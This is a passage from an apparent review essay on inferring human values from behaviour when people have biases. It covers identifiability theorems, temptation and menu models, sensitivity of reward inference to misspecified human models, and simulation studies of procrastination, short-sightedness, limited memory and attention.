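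He makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as inferring a driver's destination, where people are close to rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. The exception doesn't cover designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, so the problem gets harder as we want the system to do more.

### Adding assumptions

Most replies accept the theorem and add some structure to the problem. One approach uses tasks where the person's rewards are already known. Suppose Maria can take a tray with $10 or a tray with $5, and the system assumes that she prefers more money. If she takes the $10, that rules out the anti-rational planner. If researchers swap the trays and she still takes the $10, that rules out the indifferent planner too. The system can then apply what it has learned about her planner to cake and fruit, as in the learned planners of Shah and colleagues. But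 this works only if Maria decides about cake the same way she decides about money. A smoker, for example, may be sensible with money and still give in to every craving.

A second approach is to assume that people are close to optimal. This favours the explanation that Maria likes cake, but it also implies that daily smokers like smoking. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a weaker assumption than noisy rationality and let the person's policy change as they learn, whereas most earlier work keeps it fixed. Allowing for learning helps with beginners' mistakes but not with lasting biases.

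A third approach is to look at something other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice has a full house and Bob, who has been betting confidently, can beat her only with four tens. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want to win money and think the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his manner that he has the four tens. Her call fits both reward functions, though they are exact opposites in this hand.

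If we could see how Alice made the decision, we might be able to tell whether she is playing for money or wants Bob to win. She is playing for money if she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half. She wants Bob to win if she estimates it from his behaviour and calls when it is below half. But we would need to know which part of the process represents her chance of winning. Nothing in a brain is labelled, and even in a computer program, where a programmer may have labelled that variable, the label could be misleading.

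### Running experiments on people

A system can also intervene and see how people respond. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who chooses repeatedly among options with unknown chances of success. Suppose the options are restaurants, and the system sees where the person eats but not how good the meals are. One restaurant serves a good meal half the time, but the person remembers half of its bad meals as good, so they think its meals are good 75% of the time. An unbiased person would behave exactly the same way if the restaurant's meals really were good 75% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that when a bias is fixed like this, no method based on choices alone can beat random guessing at telling the two people apart.

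The result is better for confirmation bias, in which people dismiss bad outcomes more readily the more confident they already are. The system can arrange a long run of bad meals at the person's favourite restaurant. An unbiased person will eventually go elsewhere, while someone with a strong confirmation bias will keep coming back. If the person starts out confident enough, a long enough run can distinguish the two cases with as small a chance of error as the system's designer wants. It is still an open question whether the system could ever detect confirmation bias just by watching.

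This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose complete policy already includes the person's response to every possible run of bad meals. The test works because Biechy and colleagues assume a good deal about the planner, namely that people update their beliefs correctly on distorted experiences and then choose in a specified way. An obvious drawback is that the person has to eat the bad meals, although a gentler version of the test never overrides their choice of restaurant.

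### Temptation and menus

More specific assumptions can show which evidence a system should collect. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) considers a dieter who hides the Oreos at the back of the cupboard and occasionally eats them anyway. A robot that treated each lapse as evidence of what the dieter wants might move the Oreos to the kitchen table.

Milli uses a model by the economists Gul and Pesendorfer in which people decide in two stages. They first choose a menu, for instance by picking a restaurant, and later choose an item from that menu while under temptation. Each item has a considered value c, which is its value without temptation, and a temptation value t. At the table, the person picks the item with the highest c + t. Beforehand, they value a menu at

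highest (c + t) on the menu − highest t on the menu

The second term is the cost of facing temptation. Here are two people with different values:

| | Dieter | Cake lover |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | c = 2, t = 0 | c = 2, t = 0 |
| Cake | c = 0, t = 3 | c = 3, t = 0 |
| Chooses when both are available | Cake | Cake |
| Value of a salad-only menu | 2 | 2 |
| Value of a cake-only menu | 0 | 3 |
| Value of a menu with both | 0 | 3 |

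For both people, c + t is 2 for salad and 3 for cake, so they order the same thing from every menu. Yet the dieter would rather go to a restaurant that doesn't serve cake, and the cake lover would avoid that restaurant. Milli proves that however many choices a system has seen a person make from menus, another set of values explains all of them and ranks the items by considered value in exactly the opposite order.

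Asking people to compare menus does help. The system can ask how someone ranks "salad only", "cake only" and "both". If they rank "salad only" first, "both" second and "cake only" last, they would order the salad but find the cake hard to resist. If they are indifferent between "both" and "cake only", they would order the cake and also find it more tempting than the salad. Milli shows that the answers always reveal which item the person would choose and which tempts them more, as long as there are no ties.

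The number of questions is also manageable. Twenty items can form over a million menus, but a menu's value depends only on the item the person would choose from it and the item that tempts them most, so there are at most 210 different cases to rank. For n items, learning the full ranking takes roughly n² log n comparisons as n grows, or n log n if an approximate ranking is enough.

Choosing between menus is still behaviour, so this result also depends on its assumptions. The most questionable is that people foresee their temptations. A naive smoker who is sure of resisting will see no harm in keeping cigarettes in the house, and the system will infer that cigarettes don't tempt them. It is also a normative assumption to use people's preferences before dinner as the standard, though many dieters would share it.

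### When the human model is slightly wrong

No human model will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly errors in the inferred rewards grow as the model gets worse. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. They measure the error in a human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions. This is the average, over the person's actual choices, of the logarithm of the ratio of the choice's true probability to the probability the model gives it. It is zero when the model is exactly right.

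The discouraging theorem (their Theorem 2) applies to continuous actions, such as turning a dial. However small a model error we allow, and whatever data the system has, there is a possible person who stays within that error in every situation but whose rewards the system infers with more than half the largest possible squared error.

Suppose a system is trying to learn a person's ideal setting for a dial that runs from 0 to 1. The person sets the dial to 1, and the system infers that the ideal is close to 1. The ideal is actually close to 0, but the person is strangely attracted to a very narrow range of settings around 1. The range is so narrow that they almost never choose a setting in it, so the system's model describes their behaviour nearly perfectly. But the system's one observation happened to fall in that range. Hong and colleagues think cases like this are unlikely in practice,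 because the person's bias has to occur exactly where the data are.

The encouraging theorem (their Theorem 3) rules out such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. It says that

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × divergence

where c is now a measure of curvature and has nothing to do with the considered values in Milli's model. To see what the condition means, take any action and plot the logarithm of its probability against the reward parameter, which is the number the system wants to learn. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c.

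This gives the data a single best explanation, and moving a distance d from it lowers the average log-probability of the data by at least (c/2)d². If the human model is nearly right, the true rewards fit almost as well as the best explanation. With plenty of data, the difference in fit is at most the divergence. So if the true rewards are a distance d from the best explanation, (c/2)d² is at most the divergence, and rearranging gives the bound.

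Suppose a person chooses between A and B, and the gap in value between them is between −2 and 2. The system assumes noisy rationality with β = 1. The true gap is 1 in favour of A, but a habit pulls the person towards B with a strength of 0.4. Under the system's model, someone with this gap would choose A 73% of the time, but the person does so only 65% of the time. The divergence is about 0.0175 and c is about 0.076, so the squared error is at most 0.46 and the error at most 0.68. The system actually infers a gap of 0.6, an error of 0.4, and still correctly ranks A first.

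The theorem is much less useful for large biases. In the first section's example of a smoker, a day without cigarettes was worth one unit more than a day with them, but craving added two units to smoking. The divergence is then 0.46 and c falls to about 0.018, so the bound on the squared error is about 52. This bound adds no information, because the gap lies between −2 and 2 and the squared error therefore can't be more than 16.

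The condition can also fail for ordinary behaviour. Hong and colleagues explain that it roughly means an action that has become less attractive as the reward parameter rises can't become more attractive again. This seems natural in simple choices, since someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. But they found a simple navigation problem on a three-by-three grid that violates the condition. Going up is the best move when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

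They also work out what the bound implies for two biases. If someone discounts the future more than the model assumes, the divergence grows at most in proportion to the difference in discount factors. This guarantee is very loose. With five possible actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it ensures only that the divergence is below about 167, whereas the smoker's large bias produced a divergence of less than half a unit.

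### Tests in a gridworld and a lunar lander

Because the bounds are so loose, much of the evidence comes from the experiments by Hong and colleagues. The first set used a gridworld of eight by four squares, in which a simulated person walks towards a goal. Lava squares along the way trap the person, and they can stop at a waypoint for a smaller reward of 1. Each move has a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The system has to infer the goal's reward, which is 3.

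Some of the simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, so they took the dangerous route to the goal too often. Others were short-sighted and settled for the nearby waypoint. The system assumed that all of them were noisily rational. In all three layouts of the grid, small divergences from this assumption led to small errors in the inferred reward, and the errors grew less than proportionally as the divergences grew.

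The second set used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The system had to infer the pad's location from how the player steered. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines would push them sideways, and others had not finished learning the game. Again, small divergences were associated with small errors.

Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a single policy to imitate all ten. The more of this policy they mixed into a human model that played almost perfectly, the closer the inferred position of the pad got to the truth.

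This is good evidence that the disasters in the first theorem are not typical, but the test conditions were favourable. The system had only one number to learn, and the human model improved by moving straight towards the right answer. A designer who adds loss aversion to a planner doesn't know the right answer, and may fix one error while leaving another.

An example from Milli, which I have set in a cafeteria, shows how this can go wrong. Two of the three cake lovers choose cake and the other chooses yoghurt. Four of the six fruit lovers choose fruit and the other two choose yoghurt. In Model 1, fruit lovers choose fruit two-thirds of the time and yoghurt one-third of the time, which matches their actual choices. Model 2 reverses these proportions. The models agree about cake lovers, so Model 1 gives the observed choices four times the probability that Model 2 does.

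Yet Model 2 infers who likes what more accurately. It gives the correct set of nine labels a probability of 0.148, compared with 0.125 for Model 1. Only the three yoghurt eaters are hard to classify, and two of them are fruit lovers. The probability that a yoghurt eater is a fruit lover is two-thirds under Model 2 and a half under Model 1. Model 1 does worse because the system also wrongly assumes that the two types are equally common, and Model 2's mistake happens to cancel this out. A more accurate human model can therefore make the inferred values less accurate if the system's other assumptions are wrong.

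### Which errors a model can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask exactly which kinds of behaviour a human model can misdescribe while the system still learns a correct reward function from unlimited data. They use two standards of correctness. The weaker is that the inferred and true reward functions have the same best behaviour. The stronger is that they rank all possible policies in the same order.

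Under the weaker standard, noisy rationality tolerates any planner that makes the best action the most likely one in every situation, however the planner's mistakes are spread over the other actions. A model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error. Under the stronger standard, noisy rationality tolerates only a wrong value of β.

The first of these results suggests a rough test of which biases a designer should model. A bias that makes people choose the best option 60% of the time instead of 80% does little harm if the system only needs to know which option is best. But a craving that makes someone smoke on most days, against their long-run interest, makes the wrong action the most likely one, so the model has to include the craving. Applying the test, however, requires a normative assumption about which action is best.

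*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a system that assumes the wrong β learns the true rewards multiplied by the person's real β divided by the assumed one. The error is harmless if β is the same for all of the person's decisions, because it then changes only the scale of the rewards, which choices don't reveal anyway. But if Maria is careful with money and careless with food, a system that assumes a single β will overestimate how much she cares about money compared with food.

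Errors about discounting are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models guarantees that the system will identify the best behaviour correctly if it is wrong about the discount factor or about what each action leads to. Skalse and Abate (2024) also proved, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, that however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, some reward functions lead to a large error. In 2022 they had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct rewards.

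The reward functions that cause the trouble give a reward and later take back an amount that cancels it at the assumed discount factor. Suppose someone gets a reward of 99 for entering a room, loses 1 for each step they stay there, and loses 100 when they leave. If their discount factor is 0.99 and they leave on the next step, the loss of 100 counts as 99 when they enter, so the visit is worth nothing to them. The scheme then has no effect on their behaviour, and a system that assumes 0.99 can't tell whether it is part of their values. But if their discount factor is actually 0.98, the loss counts as only 98, and the visit is worth 1. If all the amounts were a thousand times larger, this difference could outweigh everything else they care about.

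People's values probably don't contain enormous deposits of this kind. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the limits don't exclude the true reward function. Still, estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so a designer can't count on getting the number right.

### Why the conclusions differ

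Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in a human model can lead to very large errors in the rewards, while Hong and colleagues are optimistic. They disagree partly because they measure errors in the rewards differently. Suppose Maria values cake 0.001 units more than fruit, and β is 1. She then chooses cake 50.025% of the time. If she valued fruit more by the same amount, she would choose cake 49.975% of the time. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the human model could therefore lead a system to infer the wrong preference.

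Hong and colleagues measure the distance between the numbers, which makes this error only 0.002. Skalse and Abate put all reward functions on the same scale and then compare how they rank policies. By their measure the error is 1, the largest possible, because the two reward functions rank everything in opposite orders. They prove that any human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards has this problem, including noisy rationality.

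Which measure is better depends on why Maria's choices are so evenly split. If she hardly cares which dessert she gets, the mistake barely harms her. But her choices would look the same if she cared a lot and chose almost at random. The mistake would then matter, and the bound from Hong and colleagues would also be too loose to help, because c shrinks with the square of β. If β is 0.01, then 2/c is at least 80,000.

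The two groups also differ over which cases to count. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee for every reward function the person might have, so a single counterexample defeats it. Hong and colleagues average over the data a person is likely to produce, and assume that one reward function fits those data best. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases, and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity should hold. I think this is a fair criticism of the theorem, but it is weaker against the experiments, in which inference held up under several quite different biases. Those experiments tested only simple tasks with one unknown number, however, which is close to the narrow kind of task for which Christiano already expected a simple error model to be good enough.

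## Simulations in which the bias is known

The worst cases in these proofs may be rare in practice. Testing how a wrong human model performs in ordinary cases requires comparing the rewards it infers with the person's true rewards, which nobody knows for real people. Chan and colleagues considered asking volunteers to supply their reward functions along with their behaviour. But biases might distort both the reports and the actions, and the experimenters would need a human model to correct for that. If that model were wrong, they could not tell from the experiment.

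Many researchers simulate people, as Hong and colleagues did in their gridworld. Since the researchers choose each simulated person's rewards and biases, they can check whether a value-learning system infers the right rewards. They can also change one bias at a time, which they can't do with volunteers.

### A procrastinator with nine days

In a 2017 post, Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to earn a reward by finishing a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, at a cost of 1, or relaxes, at no cost. Working once completes the task and earns her a reward of R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. The system knows the cost of working and has to infer R.

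Alice relaxes for eight days and does the task on the ninth. Someone who chose perfectly would never do this, because they would work on the first day if the reward were worth the effort and not at all otherwise.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain what she does. Suppose the reward is 2.5 and arrives the day after she works, and anything d days away keeps a fraction 1/(1 + d) of its value, as in the first section's example. On the first morning her options look like this:

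| Plan | Cost as it seems now | Reward as it seems now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work today | −1 | 2.5/2 = 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Work tomorrow | −1/2 = −0.5 | 2.5/3 = 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Never work | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She decides to work tomorrow. The next morning the numbers are the same, so she puts the task off again. On the ninth day she can't postpone it any longer, and she does it because 0.25 is better than nothing.

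Steinhardt and Evans ran reward inference on Alice's choices with two human models. Both allowed for random error of unknown size, but only the second allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After Alice had waited six days, the first model gave a very high probability that R was less than 1, meaning that she didn't care enough about the task for it to be worth doing. An assistant relying on this model might have stopped reminding her about the deadline. The second model never gave such a high probability, because strong discounting could also explain the waiting.

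For days, the first model gave high confidence to a wrong estimate of R. When Alice finally did the task, its average estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started. The model could fit the whole sequence only with a large amount of random error, and if her choices were mostly random, they revealed almost nothing about R.

Inference was easier in the second model, which correctly specified that the task was equally burdensome every day. In real life, people also put things off in the hope that tomorrow will be a better day. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, study a person for whom the burden of doing a task varies from day to day in a way that an observer can't see. The person discounts the future like the smoker in Gruber and Köszegi's second model, and foresees this either perfectly or not at all. The person becomes more likely to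 do the task as the deadline approaches. But Heidhues and Strack prove that any such pattern can arise with any degree of present bias, including none, given a suitable distribution of burdens.

In one of their examples, a driver has thirty days to pay a parking fine. They compare a driver with no present bias to one who counts everything after today at 80% of its value, and give the two slightly different distributions of costs. The drivers' chances of paying on any given day, if they haven't paid already, differ by less than 0.5%. A system could learn more by asking each day how much the driver would pay to have someone else deal with the fine. In another example, though, five days of such answers didn't usefully narrow down the bias, while twenty days did, provided the observer already knew how the person discounted the long run.

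A model that includes discounting avoids a confident mistake about Alice, but it may not establish that she cares about the task.

### Good predictions from a wrong model

A model of a person can predict behavior well and still be wrong about the person's values. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does dull work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys dull work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but with two small mistakes about the person's plan it would score 98 and look worse. Choosing the model with the best predictions would then mean choosing the wrong values. The mistake would show up only when a shortcut to the goal appeared, because the person would take it and the first model would predict more dull work.

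Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to object that real behaviour is much more detailed than this. Someone studying for an exam reads differently from someone reading for pleasure, so a system that understood the goal should predict the finer details better. But they point to the history of language modelling. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, yet models built around trees predicted the next word less well than models that treated a sentence as a string of words.

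One suggestion is to give more weight to the predictions most closely tied to the person's values, which in this example are predictions about what the person does on day 100. This seems sensible, but a designer would need to know quite a lot about the person's values to pick out those predictions.

### Biases as changes to one equation

Alice has one bias and one task. To compare many biases, Chan and colleagues started from the Bellman equation, which is the standard way to calculate the value of acting well over time:

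V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′) × [r + γV(s′)]

Here V(s) is the value of being in situation s. For each action a, the person considers every situation s′ that it could lead to, and P(s′) is the probability of ending up there. They add the immediate reward r to the value of the new situation, multiplied by a discount factor γ. They then average over the possible situations (the Σ) and take the action with the highest average (the "max"). Each bias comes from changing one part of this calculation:

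| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| max | Choose better actions more often, but not always | Random error (noisy rationality) |
| P | Exaggerate the likeliest outcomes | Illusion of control |
| P | Exaggerate the best or the worst outcomes | Optimism or pessimism |
| r | Compress large amounts and magnify losses | Loss aversion |
| r + γV | Count the best moment instead of the total | Neglect of how long things last |
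| γ | Discount more steeply, discount hyperbolically, or ignore everything after a few steps | Short-sightedness |

Every bias has an adjustable strength. For example, the illusion of control raises each probability to a power n and rescales them so that they add up to 1. If an action succeeds 80% of the time and n is 2, the person believes it succeeds 94% of the time. Loss aversion replaces a reward of size x with ln(1 + x) and also multiplies losses by c. If c is 2, a gain of 10 counts as 2.4 and a loss of 10 counts as −4.8.

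Chan and colleagues tested these biases in 20 small, randomly generated environments, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the situations carried rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 candidate reward functions. The system observed up to 30 of the simulated person's moves and then applied Bayes' rule exactly, so approximation couldn't cause errors.

They measured success by log loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability that the system finally gives to the true reward function. A system that is certain and correct scores 0. A system that has learned nothing gives each candidate a probability of 1/64 and scores ln 64, or about 4.16. A system that is confidently wrong can do much worse, scoring about 6.9 if it gives the true reward function a probability of one in a thousand.

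When the simulated people had systematic biases, a system that assumed noisy rationality sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a person on a grid who can see only a few steps ahead. The person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a bigger one further away. The system assumes that they saw both and infers that the nearby reward is almost as good.

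In many cases, a system that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. The system did better even when it confused two types of short-sightedness, assuming that the person discounted the future steeply when they ignored everything beyond a certain number of steps, or the reverse.

This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to large errors, because the proof concerns the worst possible reward function, while Chan and colleagues averaged over 64 ordinary ones. For a designer who knows that people are short-sighted but can't measure how short-sighted each person is, the simulations are more relevant, and they favour including the bias.

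### How a known bias can help

Chan and colleagues found that a system that knew a person's bias and saw enough of their behaviour could learn more from them than from a perfectly rational person. This was true at some strength of every bias they studied except loss aversion, and optimism of a certain strength was the most informative of all. They had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from.

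Suppose, for example, that a person repeatedly chooses between an option worth 1, 2 or 3 and an option worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first option, so a system can't tell from their choices whether it is worth 1, 2 or 3. A noisily rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1, 88% if it is worth 2 and 95% if it is worth 3. A system that knows β can work out the value from how often the person makes a mistake.

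Systematic biases can have the same effect. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into a lane that already contained two slower cars. There were four candidate reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about keeping up speed. A system that knew nothing would score ln 4, or 1.386. The results depended on how many steps ahead the driver planned:

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability of the true reward function |
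|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the other two cars however much they cared about speed, so watching them taught the system almost nothing about that preference. The drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged between them if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot, so the system could infer how much they cared from whether they drove badly.

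In these tests the system had an exact model of how far ahead each driver planned. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a system needs a precise model of a bias to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one, although a rough model is enough to do better than assuming noisy rationality. They also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. For driving, such demonstrations would be safer in a simulator.

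The result gives designers a second reason to represent biases, because a system that leaves them out loses information that people's mistakes contain.

### Learning the planner from data

So far the system has always had the right bias on its list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of what could happen if it didn't. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The student underestimated the time needed, but a system that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. It might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

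Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network whose structure imitates the Bellman calculation but whose details come from training. Their simulated people moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were six types of people: perfectly rational, short-sighted, overconfident about where their moves would take them, underconfident about it, and two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, naive and sophisticated. Each type also had a version that made random errors, for twelve in total.

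Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues needed a further assumption, and they tried two. The first method assumes that the system knows the person's rewards in some tasks. The system learned the planner from 7,000 such tasks, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The second assumes that people are close to rational. The system started with a planner trained to imitate perfectly rational people, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together until they fitted the behaviour.

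To score each method, Shah and colleagues calculated the best plan for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward that plan would earn. The averages over all twelve types were:

| Human model | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from perfect rationality | 86.4% |

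The learned planners did better mainly because they never failed badly. The method that assumed perfect rationality earned only 8.5% when the person was rational apart from random errors, and the method that assumed noisy rationality did relatively poorly when the person made no random errors.

Learned planners also earned less reward because a neural network only approximates the Bellman calculation. When the person was perfectly rational, a system that used an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for the first learned planner. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases.

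Their detailed results are more favourable to learning than that. The exact planner beat the first learned planner on all six types of people who made no random errors, but its share fell to 8.7% on two of the noisy types, and its overall average was only 71.9%. A planner that ignored systematic biases could also do well on this task because, as Shah and colleagues point out, it only had to identify the best square, and many of the biased people eventually walked there. A smoker who wants to quit but never does would be a harder test.

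A version of the second method that did not start from perfect rationality was the best at predicting how people would move after the walls of the grid had changed. It correctly predicted 72.4% of the perfectly rational person's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that did start from perfect rationality. Yet acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted only 25.7% of the same person's moves, but acting on its inferred rewards earned 98.1% of the maximum.

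None of the methods predicted moves very accurately, partly because several moves were often equally good. But the comparison confirms Steinhardt and Evans's warning about judging a human model by its predictions. Without a sensible starting point, the network could split behaviour into a planner and rewards in any way that fitted, and it learned a split that predicted well but was useless for helping anyone.

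In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of approximate planning by training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without learning a planner. The network learns from examples in which both are known. On the grid task from Shah and colleagues, it came close to the maximum with every type of person. It also worked on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it somewhere. The network was given only gestures towards the right place, in which the arm never picked anything up. An arm trained on the inferred rewards moved the object 82% of the way to its goal on average, compared with 90% for an arm trained on the true rewards.

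In another test, some demonstrations consistently pointed to the wrong place and others contained a lot of random movement. The network handled the consistent errors much better, because it could learn to reverse them. This fits Chan and colleagues' findings and suggests that a systematic bias may do less damage than random error once the system models it.

The drawback is that this method needs many examples of behaviour labelled with the true rewards, and the examples must come from the same sort of people, behaving in the same sort of way, as those the system will serve. These labels are easy to get in a simulator, but for real people the true rewards are what value learning is supposed to find out.

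By the time the 2019 paper came out, Shah had become less hopeful about inferring all of a person's values, and thought an AI system probably wouldn't need to know them perfectly. Shah preferred to build systems that start with an adequate understanding of people's preferences and keep learning as they act on it. For near-term applications, Shah expected specific models of known biases to work better than learned planners.

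This is a more achievable aim, but "adequate" has to include the ability to discover new kinds of mistakes. The first of the two models of Alice kept learning for nine days, but after six days it was further from the truth than at the start, because its possible explanations did not include procrastination.

### Limited memory and attention

More recent simulations model the limits that cause people's mistakes, rather than only changing one term of an equation. Forgetting is an obvious limit to model. Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who keeps forgetting a password and resetting it. A system with no model of memory might conclude that this person likes resetting passwords.

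*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulates people with imperfect memories in a T-shaped maze. The person looks into a room, sees an object such as a ball, and then has to walk to the end of the maze that has the same object. At every step, each memory of having seen the object disappears with a fixed probability. Otherwise, the person makes nearly the best possible choices given what they remember, and allows for their own forgetfulness.

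The resulting behaviour looks familiar. A person with a perfect memory looks once and goes to the right place. Someone whose memories each have a 40% chance of disappearing at every step spends longer looking. At 70%, the person walks away, forgets and goes back to check. At 100%, the person guesses without looking.

The system used these movements to estimate how fast each person forgot. After 100 steps, its estimates were off by less than 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. At first it sometimes had trouble telling apart people with similar forgetting rates, such as 40% and 60%.

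Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the person of what they had seen for a small penalty, or tell them where to go for a larger one. It mostly left people with good memories alone and gave more help, including reminders, to moderately forgetful people. It more often gave directions to people with very poor memories, who would probably have forgotten a reminder straight away. So a model of memory can be useful even when it is clear what the person wants, because memory affects which kind of help will work.

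However, the system in this experiment was given the person's goal, how the maze worked and the form the forgetting took, and had only to estimate the rate. Inferring someone's goals and their memory at the same time would be considerably harder, because a person who turns back might have forgotten something or changed their mind.

People's attention is also limited. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulate drivers who plan their route using only some of the objects on the road. The drivers weigh how useful it is to notice an object against the effort of noticing it, but habit also affects what they notice. A driver from southern California, for example, may tend to ignore ice.

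Banerjee and colleagues tested whether standard reward inference could explain a driver who ignored ice. Even when it could add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the driver's discounting and random errors, the best fit was poor. The driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted model crossed the first, mostly avoided the second and sometimes failed to reach the destination. If a system assumes the wrong planner, there may be no plausible reward function that reproduces the person's behavior. Banerjee and colleagues chose this scenario to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But a designer can at least tell from a poor fit that the human model is wrong, which isn't possible in the dull-work example.

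Their own method estimated the habits of 1,000 simulated drivers. It was better at detecting a tendency to ignore traffic cones than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so bad that most drivers pay attention to one whatever their habits, so a tendency to ignore parked cars rarely affects how they drive. The tendencies with the worst potential consequences may therefore be among the hardest to learn by watching people. As in the maze, the system was given the rewards.

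### From simulated people to real ones

In all of these studies, the researchers decided which biases their simulated people would have. The studies can show that a system fails when people have a certain bias, or succeeds when it accounts for one, but not how common the bias is among real people or whether the simulation is realistic. There are many ways to simulate a bias. *What are biases anyway*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that its author built many toy agents with preferences and biases and found that none of the designs seemed very universal. Most of the simulated people in these studies had one bias, sometimes with random errors added, whereas real people have several at once.

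Infante and colleagues argued that real people may have no settled preference between cake and fruit once we remove their mistakes. A simulation can't test this, because the programmer gives every simulated person a true reward function. It also can't test whether a craving is a mistake or a preference, because the programmer decides that by putting the craving in the planner or in the reward function.

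In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested a richer human model on data from real people, 52 of whom played a road-crossing game and 47 a highway-overtaking game. The standard model assumed that players planned for the whole game. The richer model let them look different distances ahead in different situations. It predicted 64.7% of moves in the first game, compared with 54.9% for the standard model, and 71.8% in the second, compared with 62.9%.

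The two models inferred very similar rewards, though, with average correlations of about 0.75 in the first game and 0.86 in the second. Even when Kim and colleagues trained the same model twice, the correlations were only about 0.80 to 0.88. How far ahead people look may make little difference to what one should infer about their values in these games, or both models may have made the same mistake. Each game had an official score, but nobody knows how much the players cared about it.

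## Experiments with human participants

Researchers can't directly observe what a person values, so their experiments have to work around this. Some invent a character, show volunteers how the character behaves, and ask what the character wants. Others teach volunteers a scoring rule for a game, ask them to play or judge by it, and check whether a system can recover the rule from their moves or judgments. A third group tries only to predict what people will choose, without inferring their values.

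### Tempted by donuts

Evans and colleagues invented a character who walks through a small town to get lunch. The character can choose a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or either of two branches of a donut chain. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another one time step later, so the character can enjoy a donut at first and regret it soon after.

Suppose a simplified town has one donut shop. A donut is worth 6 on arrival and −4 one step later, while a meal at the café is worth 2 on arrival and 4 one step later. The café is better overall, with a total of 6 compared with 2 for the donut. The walker discounts hyperbolically, again by the fraction 1/(1 + d), with the delay d now counted in steps. The shortest route to the café takes five steps and passes the donut shop after three.

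| Where the walker is | Value of the donut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.70 | 2/6 + 4/7 = 0.90 |
| At the donut shop | 6/1 − 4/2 = 4.00 | 2/3 + 4/4 = 1.67 |

The walker sets out for the café, reaches the donut shop and goes in. A naive walker doesn't foresee this, because they assume they will weigh the options at the donut shop the same way as they do at the start. A sophisticated walker foresees the change and takes a longer route. If that route takes six steps, the café is still worth 2/7 + 4/8 = 0.79 at the start, more than the 0.70 for ending up with a donut. The only difference in the equations is that the naive planner uses the delay d when it imagines a choice d steps ahead, while the sophisticated planner resets the delay to zero.

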